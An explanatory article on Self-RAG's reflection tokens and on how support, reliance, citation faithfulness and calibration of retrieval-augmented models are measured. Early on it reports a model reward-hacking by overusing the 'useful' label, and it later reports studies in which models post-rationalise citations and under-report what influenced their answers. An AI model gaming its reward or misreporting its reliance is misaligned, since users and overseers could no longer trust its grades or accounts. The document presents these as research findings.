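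One question was when the sequel to a film with a character called "Johnny 5" came out. The first search returned a passage about the *Johnny English* films, and the model labelled it *confusing*. The model still tried to answer "1986", but the program blocked it. The next search found *Short Circuit 2*, and the model gave the correct year, 1988.

Wu and colleagues had also tried rewarding the labels directly, but the model learned to write *useful* too often and to avoid the other two. This is reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the intended task. Self-RAG avoids this problem because its generator learns by imitating fixed labels and is not rewarded during training for favourable grades.

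Even without a reward for the labels, their meaning can drift during reinforcement learning. Wu and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the way the fine-tuned model used them. The weight of the penalty falls as training goes on:

α(t) = β + (α₀ − β)(1 − t/T)

Here t is the current training step and T is the total number of steps, 300. The weight falls from α₀ = 0.005 to β = 0.001, the weight for all other text, and is 0.003 halfway through. This holds the labels steady early on and gives the model more freedom to adjust them later.

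The table shows how often each system's answer exactly matched an accepted answer. All the models have 7 billion parameters. WebQuestions is another set of general factual questions.

| System | Natural Questions | WebQuestions | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 28.8 | 18.4 | 16.7 | 22.9 | 4.3 |
| Self-RAG | 31.4 | 17.2 | 12.8 | 14.1 | 3.6 |
| Search-R1 | 36.7 | 29.7 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 9.1 |
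| Reflective RAG | 37.7 | 30.2 | 30.3 | 30.8 | 9.9 |

Self-RAG's low scores are weak evidence about its tokens, because it ran on the original Llama 2 model while the others used the newer Qwen2.5. Exact matching also penalises its longer answers. It scored 40.2 on HotpotQA in the Open-RAG tests, where the retriever chose from a short list of passages.

The comparison with Search-R1 is more informative, since both used the same base model. Reflective RAG was ahead by an average of 1.0 point, and by 2.0 points with 3B models. Wu and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of the 1.0 point could be due to chance. The larger Reflective RAG also made fewer searches per HotpotQA question, 1.7 compared with 2.8 for Search-R1.

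The labels helped only if they were reasonably accurate and the program acted on them. On Natural Questions, the complete 3B system scored 36.0, compared with 33.4 for Search-R1, which has no labels. The system scored lower than Search-R1 without the label correction (31.7) or without the rule during reinforcement learning (30.8).

A further test with the 7B model suggests that much of the improvement came from the extra searches themselves. The system scored 35.6 on Natural Questions and 26.7 on 2WikiMultiHopQA without the rule when answering, and 37.7 and 30.3 with it. When the program forced an extra search regardless of the label, the scores were 37.3 and 31.3, about as good overall. The label's main benefit here was to avoid unnecessary searches.

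### Software that only prompts a model to grade

Some software resembles Self-RAG but has no trained reflection tokens. *RAGSmith* (2025) notes that popular programming libraries offer "agentic RAG", in which a prompt tells a model to search when uncertain and to check its answer against the retrieved text. This usually involves no special fine-tuning. *Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) likewise describes reflection in practice as prompting an agent to criticise and revise its output. Sometimes a second agent provides the criticism, acting as an external verifier.

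Prompting works with closed models and takes minutes to set up. A strong current model may well grade passages better than a fine-tuned Llama 2 did in 2023. But the grades depend on the model and the wording of the prompt, and the program often receives only a single word, without the probabilities that Self-RAG's scoring formula requires.

The name alone therefore doesn't identify the method. A program that accepts any chat model and asks it whether a passage is relevant is a prompted imitation, even if its documentation calls it Self-RAG. The LlamaIndex version described earlier does run the trained generator. Asai and colleagues' 2023 results are not evidence that a prompted imitation works, and the case for trained tokens is no weaker if an imitation does badly.

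*ReflectiveRAG* (Verma, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) presents a system from Amazon that is unrelated to Reflective RAG, despite the similar name. It is designed for collections in which most passages are irrelevant or repetitive, and as a lightweight alternative to methods that need resource-intensive reinforcement learning.

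## What does the support token claim, and when is that claim true?

A *fully supported* token means that the retrieved passage backs every claim in the sentence that needs checking. The token is correct if anyone who accepts the passage must also accept those claims. It doesn't mean that the claims are true, or that the model took them from the passage. Some outputs printed in the Self-RAG paper carry the token even though their passages don't back them.

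### A working definition

Asai and colleagues describe the highest grade in three ways that don't quite agree. In their list of tokens, the passage must support every "verification-worthy" statement in the text. In their appendix, the grade measures how much of the text the passage entails. Their instructions to GPT-4, which produced the critic's training labels, reserve the grade for text that is "almost identical" to part of the passage. An accurate paraphrase would satisfy the first two descriptions but might fail the third.

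The worked example in those instructions is more lenient than any of the three. The sentence to be graded states that word embeddings (vectors that represent words) are used for tasks including text classification and understanding synonyms. The passage mentions neither use, but the label is still *fully supported*. The explanation given is that the evidence covers all the applications, but the applications listed there come from the passage instead of the sentence. GPT-4's prompt for grading support included this example.

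*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) offers a clearer standard, called "attributable to identified sources". A sentence meets it if an ordinary reader would agree with the statement "According to this passage, [sentence]".

Before applying the test, the reader works out what the sentence means in context. In a conversation about George Harrison's first solo album, "he was 25 years old" means that Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* came out. A passage supports this if it states that he was born on 25 February 1943 and that the album was released in November 1968. Without this step, the reader wouldn't know which man and which date the passage has to cover.

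Liu and colleagues treat every statement about the outside world as "verification-worthy", even "The Pope is Catholic", because what seems obvious to one reader may not be to another. They exclude only questions to the user and statements the system makes about itself. Self-RAG's labelling instructions are narrower because they exempt common sense and opinions from retrieval. A sentence about the Pope's religion might therefore have no passage and no support token in Self-RAG, while Liu and colleagues would count it as unsupported.

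### Relevance, truth, usefulness and reliance

Support is a relation between a sentence and a retrieved passage, so a supported sentence can still lack other qualities that readers want. The invented examples below all respond to the question "What is the capital of Germany?"

| Case | Passage | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passage, no support | "The capital of Germany is Berlin." | "The capital of Germany is Munich." |
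| Support, but the sentence is false | "The capital of Germany is Bonn." | "The capital of Germany is Bonn." |
| True sentence, no support | "Berlin lies on the river Spree." | "The capital of Germany is Berlin." |
| Support, but the sentence is not useful | "Berlin, the capital of Germany, lies on the river Spree." | "Berlin lies on the river Spree." |
| Support, but no reliance | "The capital of Germany is Berlin." | "The capital of Germany is Berlin", which the model would also have written without the passage |

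The generator grades relevance before it writes the sentence, so a *relevant* token can't show whether the sentence agrees with the passage. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately avoid judging whether a statement is factual, and leave source quality to a separate assessment. A support token can be correct even if the sentence comes from an outdated or inaccurate page.

Support and usefulness can even be negatively correlated. Across the four AI search engines that Liu and colleagues audited, the correlation between citation precision and perceived usefulness was −0.96. They attribute this to some systems copying or closely paraphrasing web pages, which made the citations accurate but brought in statements that had little to do with the question.

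### Four outputs from the Self-RAG paper

Asai and colleagues print sample outputs with their passages, so readers can apply the "according to" test themselves. For one PopQA question, the generator answered that Sam Harris wrote *The Lie*, and graded the passage *relevant* and the sentence *fully supported*. The passage describes *Lying*, a 2011 book by Harris. It contains no information about who wrote *The Lie*, and the human annotators marked both tokens as wrong. The similar titles probably caused both errors. If so, the relevance token did not provide an independent check on the support token.

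A subtler error appears in an answer about when Sunday became the seventh day of the week. The generator wrote that Constantine's adoption of Sunday as a day of rest in AD 321 "made Sunday the seventh day of the week", and graded this *fully supported*. The passage mentions the adoption and the decree of 321, but it says that the seven-day week continued alongside an older cycle for decades, and it doesn't say that the decree changed Sunday's position in the week. The claim that answers the question is therefore unsupported, and the correct grade is *partially supported*. Asai and colleagues nevertheless present the output as a success, noting only that the passage supports the adoption in 321.

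In a biography of the film director Sergei Bodrov, the first sentence gives his date of birth and profession, which the passage supports, and carries a correct *fully supported* token. The next two sentences each follow a *continue* token but are missing a support token. They state that Bodrov was born in Moscow and that he is president of the Russian Guild of Film Producers. Neither claim is in the passage, which mentions Moscow and the word "President" only because Bodrov chaired the jury of a Moscow film festival.

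The annotators judged the biography only partly supported but counted its relevance and support tokens as correct, because the only support token belongs to the first sentence. Every support token in a set of outputs could therefore be correct even if many sentences were unsupported. The *continue* tokens for the other two sentences were wrong, since the passage can't verify either one. A reader who sees one *fully supported* token at the start of a paragraph could assume that it covers all three sentences.

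The support token was correct in the biography of Rory Tapner, the British banker mentioned earlier. The generator misstated how long he ran Coutts, then marked its own sentence as contradicted by the passage. Matching words alone would have suggested support, because the sentence and passage share a name, an employer and a starting date.

The next sentence in the same biography is a more doubtful case. It says Tapner was born on 30 September 1959 in London, and the generator graded it *fully supported*. The printed passage contains the date and calls him a UK businessman, but doesn't mention London. The paper cuts the passage short, so the missing part might name his birthplace.

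### Cases where the definition is hard to apply

Some sentences need more than one passage to support them. Liu and colleagues give the example of a sentence that says cycling improves cardiovascular health and lowers cholesterol. If one page covers only the heart and another only cholesterol, each partially supports the sentence, and together they fully support it. Rashkin and colleagues' standard allows for this because it tests a sentence against a set of sources. In Self-RAG, the correct grade for this sentence would be *partially supported* with either page.

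*Partially supported* also covers different faults. The unsupported part may be a harmless detail or, as with Constantine, the whole point of the sentence, and the passage may omit it or contradict it. Liu and colleagues would give a citation partial support if it backs one part of a statement and contradicts another. By that rule, the Tapner sentence should be *partially supported*, because the passage confirms that he took over Coutts in 2010. Self-RAG's instructions put contradictions in the lowest category and don't cover how to grade a sentence that is half right.

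The instructions also don't say how to grade a sentence when the passage backs everything except a minor detail. Full support requires the passage to back all the information in the text, while partial support applies when "major information" is missing. The token grades only the sentence as a whole. Grading each claim in a sentence separately would resolve many of these cases and show the reader which part lacks evidence.

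Whether a passage supports a sentence can also depend on what the reader already knows. Rashkin and colleagues describe a passage that gives the running times of three films as 178, 179 and 201 minutes, and a sentence that says the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy lasts 558 minutes. The sum is correct, but the reader has to know that these three films make up the trilogy, and some readers won't. Partly because of such cases, the researchers had five people judge every example.

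Self-RAG's instructions forbid outside knowledge, but understanding a passage always requires some. A workable rule is to allow knowledge that helps a reader understand the passage, such as arithmetic or the meaning of a word, and to exclude knowledge that adds a new fact. In a borderline example from the Self-RAG paper, the generator wrote that the singer G. Venugopal was born "in India" and graded the sentence *fully supported*. The passage calls him an Indian singer, which makes an Indian birthplace likely but doesn't support the claim, because people can be Indian without having been born in India.

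The strength of a claim matters as well. A passage saying that a drug "may reduce" migraines in some patients doesn't support the sentence "The drug reduces migraines", despite the similar wording. A passage saying that the drug reduces migraines does support a sentence saying that it may, since the weaker claim follows from the stronger one. Rashkin and colleagues told their annotators to withhold full credit if a sentence was misleadingly worded, left out important context or changed even slight details. Under that rule, a sentence that drops "in some patients" wouldn't get full credit either.

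### Why a supported answer may come from memory

A model relies on a passage if its answer depends on that passage. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) call a source "corroborative" if it supports a text and "contributive" if it influenced the text. They discuss influence mainly for training data, but the distinction applies equally to retrieved passages.

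Even a perfectly accurate support token doesn't show whether the generator took its answer from the passage. Suppose the generator reads that Berlin is the capital of Germany and then writes the same thing. It may have relied on the passage, or it may have written "Berlin" even without it. The question, passage and sentence are the same in both cases, so the correct support grade is *fully supported* either way.

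Self-RAG's training does not teach the generator to use the support token to show that it relied on a passage, because the training sentences existed before the retriever found passages for them.

Asai and colleagues looked for signs that answers came from memory. They took correct answers to TriviaQA and PopQA questions and checked whether the accepted answer appeared in the retrieved passages. It was missing for only 2% of Self-RAG's correct answers, compared with 15–20% for three other models. But finding "Berlin" in a passage doesn't show that the model needed the passage to write "Berlin". The program also favours candidates with high support scores, which would lower the 2% figure even if the generator often answered from memory.

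Someone checking a date needs only a passage that states it, whether or not the model relied on that passage. Reliance matters to someone who wants to know whether correcting a document will correct the system's answers. It also matters when a source and a model agree, because the agreement is additional evidence only if the model would have given the same answer without the source.

### Citations added afterwards

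Some systems write an answer first and look for sources later, a method known as post-hoc citation. According to the survey *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (2025), 18% of the methods that use external evidence work this way. Sources found afterwards may support the answer, but the answer can't have depended on them.

Saxena, Padia and colleagues (2025), in *Generation-Time vs. Post-hoc Citation*, compared methods that cite while writing with methods that cite afterwards. On ALCE, the most advanced post-hoc method found 75% of the reference citations, and the most advanced method that cited while writing found 37%. On FEVER, a set of claims to check, citing while writing was more precise but found far fewer of the reference citations. The researchers recommend post-hoc citation for most high-stakes uses. They measured whether the citations were correct and complete, not whether the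 answers depended on them.

In Self-RAG's training examples, citations are added after the text was written. In use, the model has the passage in its prompt as it writes, so it can rely on the passage but doesn't necessarily do so.

### Tests that alter the passages

Researchers test whether a model relies on its sources by changing the passages and checking how the output responds. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a citation faithful if the cited document both supports the statement and helped to cause it. They call it post-rationalisation when the model answers from memory and then picks a document that seems to match.

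Researchers tested Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. After the model had answered a question with citations, they copied a few words from a cited statement, such as "Emperor penguin", into another document and had the model answer again. The name alone is no evidence for a claim about penguins, so a citation to the altered document suggests that the model is matching words.

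When a randomly chosen document was altered, the model cited it for the same statement in 12% of cases. The figure was 57% for documents that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for documents it had cited for something else. These percentages cover only cases where the original statement reappeared in the new answer.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test with Qwen2.5 7B and added a control without the planted words. In one case, the model correctly said that Heath Ledger plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. After the researchers added "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in the prompt.

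The planted words caused the model to cite the altered document for 9–15% of the sentences tested on three sets of questions based on Wikipedia, and for 3% on a set based on other web pages. The control was especially important for documents that the model had already cited for something else. Counting any citation to the altered document gave a rate of 79–90%, but the model had also cited all of those documents before the change. Counting only citations for the sentence in question gave 11–20%.

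Khan and Bhuyan also tested Search-R1 and two other agents trained from the same model by reinforcement learning, mainly to give correct answers. None did detectably better, and one did slightly worse on the web pages. The researchers supplied fixed passages and turned off the agents' search, so the agents might behave differently in normal use.

The test can be interpreted another way. The prompt tells the model to answer from the passages, and the altered passage contains some of the answer's words. Citing that passage could be a clumsy attempt to follow the prompt rather than a sign that the answer came from memory. The Ledger answer may well have come from the article about him, in which case only the citation was wrong. The test shows that a citation can move without good reason, but it doesn't show where the answer came from.

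Experiments on a model's internal signals also suggest that citing and answering can be separate processes. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, gave Llama 3.1 8B the same question with a relevant document and with an irrelevant one. They copied internal signals from one run into the other to see which affected the decision to cite. That decision depended heavily on whether the name in the question also appeared in the document. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences.

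In Self-RAG, planted words can't change which passage a candidate sentence cites, because each candidate has only one passage to cite. They could still raise the support score of a candidate based on the wrong passage and lead the program to choose it. Neither experiment tested Self-RAG, so we don't know how often this would happen.

### Tests that remove the passages

Removing a passage is a more direct test of reliance. Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, used this idea to train a model to cite better without human labels. For a statement r, they calculate two scores:

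Drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

Hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

C is all the text supplied to the model, E is the set of sentences that it cites for r, and p is the probability that it assigns to r. Drop is high if the model needs the cited sentences to write the statement. Hold is high if those sentences are enough without the rest. Added together, the two scores give the reward:

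Reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose a model gives a statement a probability of 0.6 with all the text, 0.5 with only the cited sentences and 0.1 without them. Drop is 1.79, Hold is −0.18 and the reward is 1.61. Now suppose the model already knows the fact, so the three probabilities are 0.60, 0.58 and 0.55. The reward is only 0.05, even if the cited sentences state the fact word for word. The model relies on the cited sentences much less in the second case, although they support the statement equally well.

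Chuang and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model suggest up to ten sets of citations for each statement, and kept the set with the highest reward. This raised the model's average citation score from 73.8 to 77.5 on LongBench-Cite, a test with long documents in which GPT-4o judged whether the cited text supported each statement. Training the model to prefer the better citations and then choosing among candidates again raised the score to 79.1. Choosing citations by how much the model relied on them therefore also improved support, which makes sense because the text a model uses often contains the evidence for its statement.

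The removal test can also miss reliance. If two passages state the same fact and the model cites only one, the fact is still available after the cited passage is removed. The probability may then barely fall, even if the model used the cited passage.

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether models can report their own reliance on information they are given. They gave a model a question with information that pointed to a particular answer, such as a user's suggestion or a retrieved passage, then removed the information and collected four new answers. They counted the information as influential if the model gave the suggested answer with it, but at most once in the four attempts without it. They counted it as non-influential if the model gave that answer at least three times without it, or did not give it when the information was present. They left out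 cases in between.

The model also had to end its answer by naming the information it had relied on, or by writing "none". The researchers scored these statements by balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on influential and non-influential cases, so guessing scores 0.50. Eleven leading models, including GPT-5.5, scored between 0.50 and 0.66 on users' suggestions. Most of them rarely mentioned a suggestion that had changed their answer.

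Zhou and colleagues then trained four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. They kept each model's reasoning and answer but replaced the final statement with the result of the removal test. Balanced accuracy on users' suggestions rose from 0.49–0.80 to 0.85–0.90. For one model, they also used passages written to argue for wrong answers to science questions, and its accuracy rose from 0.66 to 0.77–0.84. A similar label could complement the support token, although the researchers did not test Self-RAG.

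Training on one kind of information did not carry over to others. A model trained only on users' suggestions became worse at reporting whether it had relied on a software tool's output, and its accuracy fell from 0.72 to 0.53. The removal test also counts a passage as having no influence if it only makes the model more confident in an answer it would have given anyway.

In most of the remaining errors, the model credited outside information that only agreed with the answer it would have given anyway. Zhou and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a trained model wrongly credited outside information, and 48 were of this kind.

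## How often are the tokens right, and why do they go wrong?

In a small check of Self-RAG's output, people agreed with 90% of its support tokens on PopQA and 85% in biographies. The sample contained too few unsupported answers to measure how often the generator labels them as unsupported. Some of the token errors probably come from GPT-4's labels, and others from the generator's training or the way the program picks sentences.

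### From GPT-4's labels to the critic's

GPT-4 labelled a sample, the critic learned to reproduce those labels, and the generator learned to grade from the critic's labels. Mistakes can enter at every step.

To check GPT-4's labels, Asai and colleagues labelled 20 random examples of each token type themselves. They agreed with GPT-4 on 95% of the retrieval labels, 95% of the relevance labels, 90% of the support labels and 80% of the usefulness labels. Most disagreements about usefulness were between neighbouring grades, either 1 and 2 or 4 and 5.

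Twenty examples leave a lot of room for chance. For support, 90% means 18 out of 20. A standard formula for the 95% margin of error on a proportion, the Wilson interval, is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

where p is the observed share, n is the number of examples and z is 1.96. With p = 0.9 and n = 20, the interval runs from 0.70 to 0.97. GPT-4's real rate of agreement with the researchers on support could therefore be anywhere from about 70% to 97%.

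The researchers judged the examples using the same instructions and worked examples they had given GPT-4. One of those worked examples gives *fully supported* to a sentence that its passage doesn't back. Agreement between GPT-4 and the researchers shows that GPT-4 applied the instructions much as they would, but the instructions could still be too lenient.

On examples it wasn't trained on, the critic matched GPT-4 on 93.8% of retrieval labels, 93.5% of support labels, 80.2% of relevance labels and 73.5% of usefulness labels. Only two of the four token types exceeded 90% agreement, although the paper's main text reports that most did. An alternative critic, based on a 3B FLAN model, matched only 73.1% of support labels but 82.0% of relevance labels, slightly more than the 7B critic.

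These percentages measure how often the critic agrees with GPT-4, its teacher, so a sentence that both graded too generously counts as a success. We can estimate how often the critic disagrees with people by combining the two sets of figures. People disagreed with GPT-4 on 10% of the support labels, and the critic disagreed with GPT-4 on 6.5%. The critic's disagreement with people could therefore be anywhere from 3.5%, if every departure from GPT-4 corrects one of its mistakes, to 16.5%, if the two sets of disagreements don't overlap.

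| Token | GPT-4 agrees with people | Critic agrees with GPT-4 | Possible range for critic and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 95% | 93.8% | 88.8–98.8% |
| Relevance | 95% | 80.2% | 75.2–85.2% |
| Support | 90% | 93.5% | 83.5–96.5% |
| Usefulness | 80% | 73.5% | 53.5–93.5% |

The ranges treat the first two columns as exact. The uncertainty from checking only 20 examples makes the true ranges wider.

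### People check the generator's own tokens

The generator's tokens matter most because they steer the answer and a user might see them. Asai and colleagues had annotators read a sample of finished outputs with the cited passages and judge whether each output was plausible and supported, and whether its relevance and support tokens were correct.

| Judgment | PopQA | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance token correct | 95.0% | 90.0% |
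| Support token correct | 90.0% | 85.0% |
| Output plausible and supported | 92.5% | 70.0% |

This is the only test of Self-RAG described so far that compares the generator's grades with the evidence. It didn't cover the retrieval or usefulness tokens.

The paper reports a sample size of 50, but 92.5% of 50 is 46.25, which isn't a whole number of outputs. All six percentages are possible with 40 outputs per test. With 40, the confidence intervals for the support token would be 77% to 96% on PopQA and 71% to 93% on biographies, so the five-point difference between the two tests could easily be due to chance.

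The generator's relevance tokens agreed with people more often than the critic's agreed with GPT-4, but the generator had an easier test, so this doesn't show that it became better than the critic it learned from. For both PopQA and biographies, the program could choose among ten passages, and it favoured candidates with high relevance scores. The annotators saw only the passages used for the final output, most of which were relevant.

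On biographies, 85% of the support tokens were correct, but only 70% of the outputs were plausible and supported. These figures can both be right because a *partially supported* token can be correct even though its sentence lacks full support. Some unsupported sentences also have no support token to count, as in the biography of Sergei Bodrov.

### The critic on medical text

The tests above used the same or similar kinds of text to those the critic and generator were trained on. While developing Self-BioRAG, Jeong and colleagues tested the original critic on biomedical requests, again treating GPT-4's labels as correct. They also tested their own critics, trained on labels from the same biomedical collection.

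| Token | Original critic, original test | Original critic, biomedical test | Self-BioRAG critic, 7B | Self-BioRAG critic, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 93.8% | 65.8% | 73.1% | 75.3% |
| Relevance | 80.2% | 88.5% | 91.2% | 91.8% |
| Support | 93.5% | 69.9% | 75.9% | 77.2% |
| Usefulness | 73.5% | 78.2% | 89.3% | 91.2% |

The original critic's agreement with GPT-4 fell by 28 points on retrieval and almost 24 on support, but rose on relevance and usefulness. Judging whether a passage backs a specific claim about a treatment often takes more medical knowledge than judging whether it is about the right disease, which may take little.

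Unfamiliar text explains only part of the drop. Training on biomedical labels raised agreement on support by just 6 points, and nearly doubling the critic's size added 1.3. The critic may have needed more examples, since Jeong and colleagues sampled only 5,000 requests to label. GPT-4 may also have graded medical evidence inconsistently, leaving the critic no stable rule to learn. The researchers didn't compare GPT-4's labels with doctors' judgments, so we can't tell these explanations apart from the results.

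The test covers only the critic. But the generator learned to grade from this critic's labels, so the 85–90% accuracy on general questions is a poor guide to how well the generator would grade medical answers.

### Why overall accuracy can mislead

Suppose that passages fully support 900 out of 1,000 sentences. A grader that marks every sentence *supported* is right 90% of the time, yet it never catches an error. A second grader could have the same accuracy and be far more useful:

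| | Always *supported* | Useful grader |
|---|---|---|
| Supported sentences marked *supported* | 900 of 900 | 840 of 900 |
| Unsupported sentences caught | 0 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 77% |
| Share of *supported* marks that are correct | 90% | 95% |

Balanced accuracy gives both kinds of sentence equal weight, so a grader no longer scores well by ignoring the rare kind. The last row matters most to someone who reads only the sentences marked *supported*. For that reader, the useful grader cuts the error rate from 10% to about 5%.

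The PopQA results have this problem. The annotators found 92.5% of the outputs plausible and supported, so a grader that marked all of these outputs *fully supported* would have been right at least 92.5% of the time. The generator's actual tokens were right slightly less often, at 90%. With about 40 outputs, that difference is only one answer. The two percentages may also cover slightly different outputs, because Asai and colleagues left out those that the generator had graded *irrelevant* or *no support* when they calculated the 92.5%. The generator may well be good at telling supported from unsupported answers, but a score of 90% is not evidence of it.

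Adding more outputs of the same kind would improve the estimate of the generator's detection rate only slowly. If the sample had 40 outputs, only three of those judged were implausible or unsupported. A generator that detects half of all unsupported answers would still flag three out of three one time in eight. To measure the detection rate, researchers would need a sample with many unsupported sentences and separate error rates for each grade. For support, Asai and colleagues don't report the mix of grades in the critic's test, or the error rate for each grade for either the critic or the generator.

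### Are the probabilities accurate?

Self-RAG's scoring formula uses the probabilities of the critique tokens, so a token can be correct while the number behind it misleads. Probabilities are well calibrated if they match how often the event occurs. Among sentences to which the generator gives a 0.8 probability of *fully supported*, about 80% should really be fully supported. The usual measure of the mismatch is expected calibration error (ECE):

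ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here researchers sort the n examples into bins by confidence, with n_b examples in bin b. For each bin, they take the gap between the share of correct answers and the average confidence. Suppose 60 of 100 sentences have a confidence of 0.9 and 80% of them are supported, while the other 40 have a confidence of 0.6 and 50% are supported. Both gaps are 0.1, so the ECE is 0.1.

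Overconfidence affects which sentence is chosen even if the generator ranks the candidates in the right order. If it gives every candidate a support score between 0.95 and 1, the support term hardly varies, and the choice depends mostly on the probability of the text or the usefulness score. A user who wants to discard sentences below a certain support score also needs to know how often sentences with that score are actually supported. Asai and colleagues report no calibration results for the reflection tokens.

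The generator can't fill this gap by assessing its own calibration. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, proves a limit on any method that estimates calibration error without correct labels to compare against:

sup_Δ E[ |V − ECE(Δ)| ] ≥ min(L, 1) / 2

V is the estimate, and Δ is the true gap between accuracy and confidence at each level of confidence. L limits how quickly that gap can change from one level to the next. "Sup" means the inequality describes the worst case over all gaps within that limit. If L is at least 1, the worst-case expected error is at least 0.5, however many unlabelled examples the method examines.

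A simple version of the proof imagines two worlds. In both, a model answers the same questions in the same words with a confidence of 0.9. In one world 90% of its answers are correct, so the ECE is 0, and in the other only 50% are, so the ECE is 0.4. Without labels, the two worlds look identical and any method must give the same estimate in both. An estimate of 0.2 is off by 0.2 in each, and any other is further off in one of them. (The second case in Wang's printed proof would require accuracy above 100%, but the argument works with an overconfident model, as here, and a somewhat smaller bound.)

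The theorem also applies to an outside judge that has only the questions and answers, so replacing the generator with a stronger model doesn't remove the need for labelled examples.

But the theorem doesn't rule out useful grades, because a badly overconfident model can still give its correct answers higher scores than its wrong ones. In Wang's own tests of three models on MMLU, confidence and accuracy rose together, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. The claim in one of the paper's headings that self-evaluation provides "zero information" is true only of calibration error in the worst case, not of whether a particular answer is right.

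Another reason for caution in applying the result to support tokens is that support depends almost entirely on the passage and the sentence, both of which a grader can read. The two worlds can look identical because the text of an answer needn't reveal whether it is true, but a sufficiently careful reader could supply the missing labels for support. We would still need some labelled examples to find out whether a given grader is that careful.

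Measuring calibration takes many examples, even when they are labelled. Wang shows that the error of the best possible estimate shrinks roughly as (Lε/m)^(1/3), where ε is the model's error rate and m is the number of labelled examples. Ignoring constant factors and setting L to 1, a grader that errs 10% of the time would need 1,000 examples to bring the estimation error down to about 0.05. With 40 examples, the estimation error is about 0.14, so we would have learned little about calibration even from a full set of probabilities from the PopQA check.

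### Mistakes inherited from GPT-4

The generator may have learned GPT-4's mistakes through the critic. Consistent mistakes do more harm than random ones, whose effect is limited because similar examples with correct labels outweigh them. If the critic mislabelled 2% of the 145,619 pairs in the same way, the generator would have trained on about 2,900 examples of that mistake.

The lenient worked example in GPT-4's instructions is a plausible source of such a bias, and the printed training examples give this explanation some support. The critic graded the story about delegating tasks too generously. It also rated a sentence saying that a computer can "directly access and manipulate" its primary memory *fully supported*, though the passage says only that this memory stores information for immediate use. But the critic wasn't always lenient. It rated a sentence about German shepherds in police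 work and disability assistance *partially supported*, and the passage printed in the paper mentions only police work.

The rates of disagreement also fit this explanation. People disputed 10% of GPT-4's support labels and 10% of the generator's support tokens on PopQA. This is weak evidence because the two samples were tiny and contained different sentences. A better test would have GPT-4 grade the outputs on which the generator and the annotators disagreed. The generator probably inherited its mistakes if GPT-4 made the same ones, but they arose later if GPT-4 graded those outputs correctly.

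On medical text, many of the mistakes did arise later, when the critic imitated GPT-4. The original critic disagreed with GPT-4 on 30% of the support labels there, so it often failed to reproduce GPT-4's judgments, whether or not those judgments were right.

### Training on other writers' sentences

The generator learned from grades of reference answers, so its training included no grades of its own errors. A reference answer in the training data usually gets *no support* because the retriever found nothing suitable, so the passage tends to be on a different subject. When the generator writes from a passage, its errors are more likely to be small, such as a wrong date, a missing qualification or a book with a similar title, and these are harder to spot than a passage on the wrong subject.

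The training data may also lead the model to give high grades too often, because searching with the whole reference answer made supporting evidence easier to find than it is for a new question. A model trained mostly on *fully supported* examples will tend to predict that label when the evidence is ambiguous.

Recent work on uncertainty suggests that practice on a model's own errors can help a great deal. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, had a model answer factual questions and state its confidence p, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The reward was 2p − p² for a correct answer and −p² for a wrong one. If the model's real chance of being right is q, its expected reward is

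q(2p − p²) + (1 − q)(−p²) = 2pq − p² = q² − (p − q)²

which is highest when p equals q, so the model does best by stating its true chance. With a 30% chance of being right, a stated confidence of 0.9 earns −0.27 on average, and 0.3 earns 0.09.

Training cut the expected calibration error from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose from 34.5% to 35.8%. The share of errors stated with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6% to 3.9%.

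In a second experiment, Guo and colleagues trained a model to write an uncertainty marker in the middle of its reasoning, which is closer to a reflection token. A correct answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it. A wrong answer lost 2 points without the marker and scored 0 with it. If q is the chance that the answer is right, writing the marker gives a higher expected score when 3.5q > 5q − 2(1 − q), or when q is below about 57%.

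Across six datasets, the share of wrong answers that contained the marker rose from 38.0% to 58.7%, so about two in five errors still came with no warning. Accuracy rose from 17.7% to 28.5%. Part of that gain may come from formatting, because only 58.9% of the model's responses originally ended with an answer line, and afterwards almost all of them did.

Guo and colleagues also built a pipeline in which a small classifier decides when to retrieve based on the model's internal signals. It sent 88.2% of the wrong answers in a separate development set to retrieval, compared with 15.1% before training. This figure is for the whole pipeline, not for how often the marker alone catches an error.

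These experiments measured whether answers were correct, not whether a passage supported them. They also didn't compare training on a model's own answers with training on other people's, so they only make the explanation more plausible. Applying the same method to support tokens would take more work, because a program can easily check a short answer against the accepted one, but a person or another model would have to read the sentence and its passage for each support grade.

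### When the same model writes and grades

The generator grades the sentences it writes, so one misunderstanding can make both a sentence and its grade wrong. For example, it mistook Sam Harris's *Lying* for a book called *The Lie* and graded its answer *fully supported*.

A check can be much less useful when the grader makes the same mistakes as the writer. Suppose 10% of sentences are unsupported and the grader misses 10% of those. Then 1% of all sentences are unsupported and undetected. If the grader instead misses 60% of the unsupported sentences because it misreads the passage the same way the writer did, the share rises to 6%.

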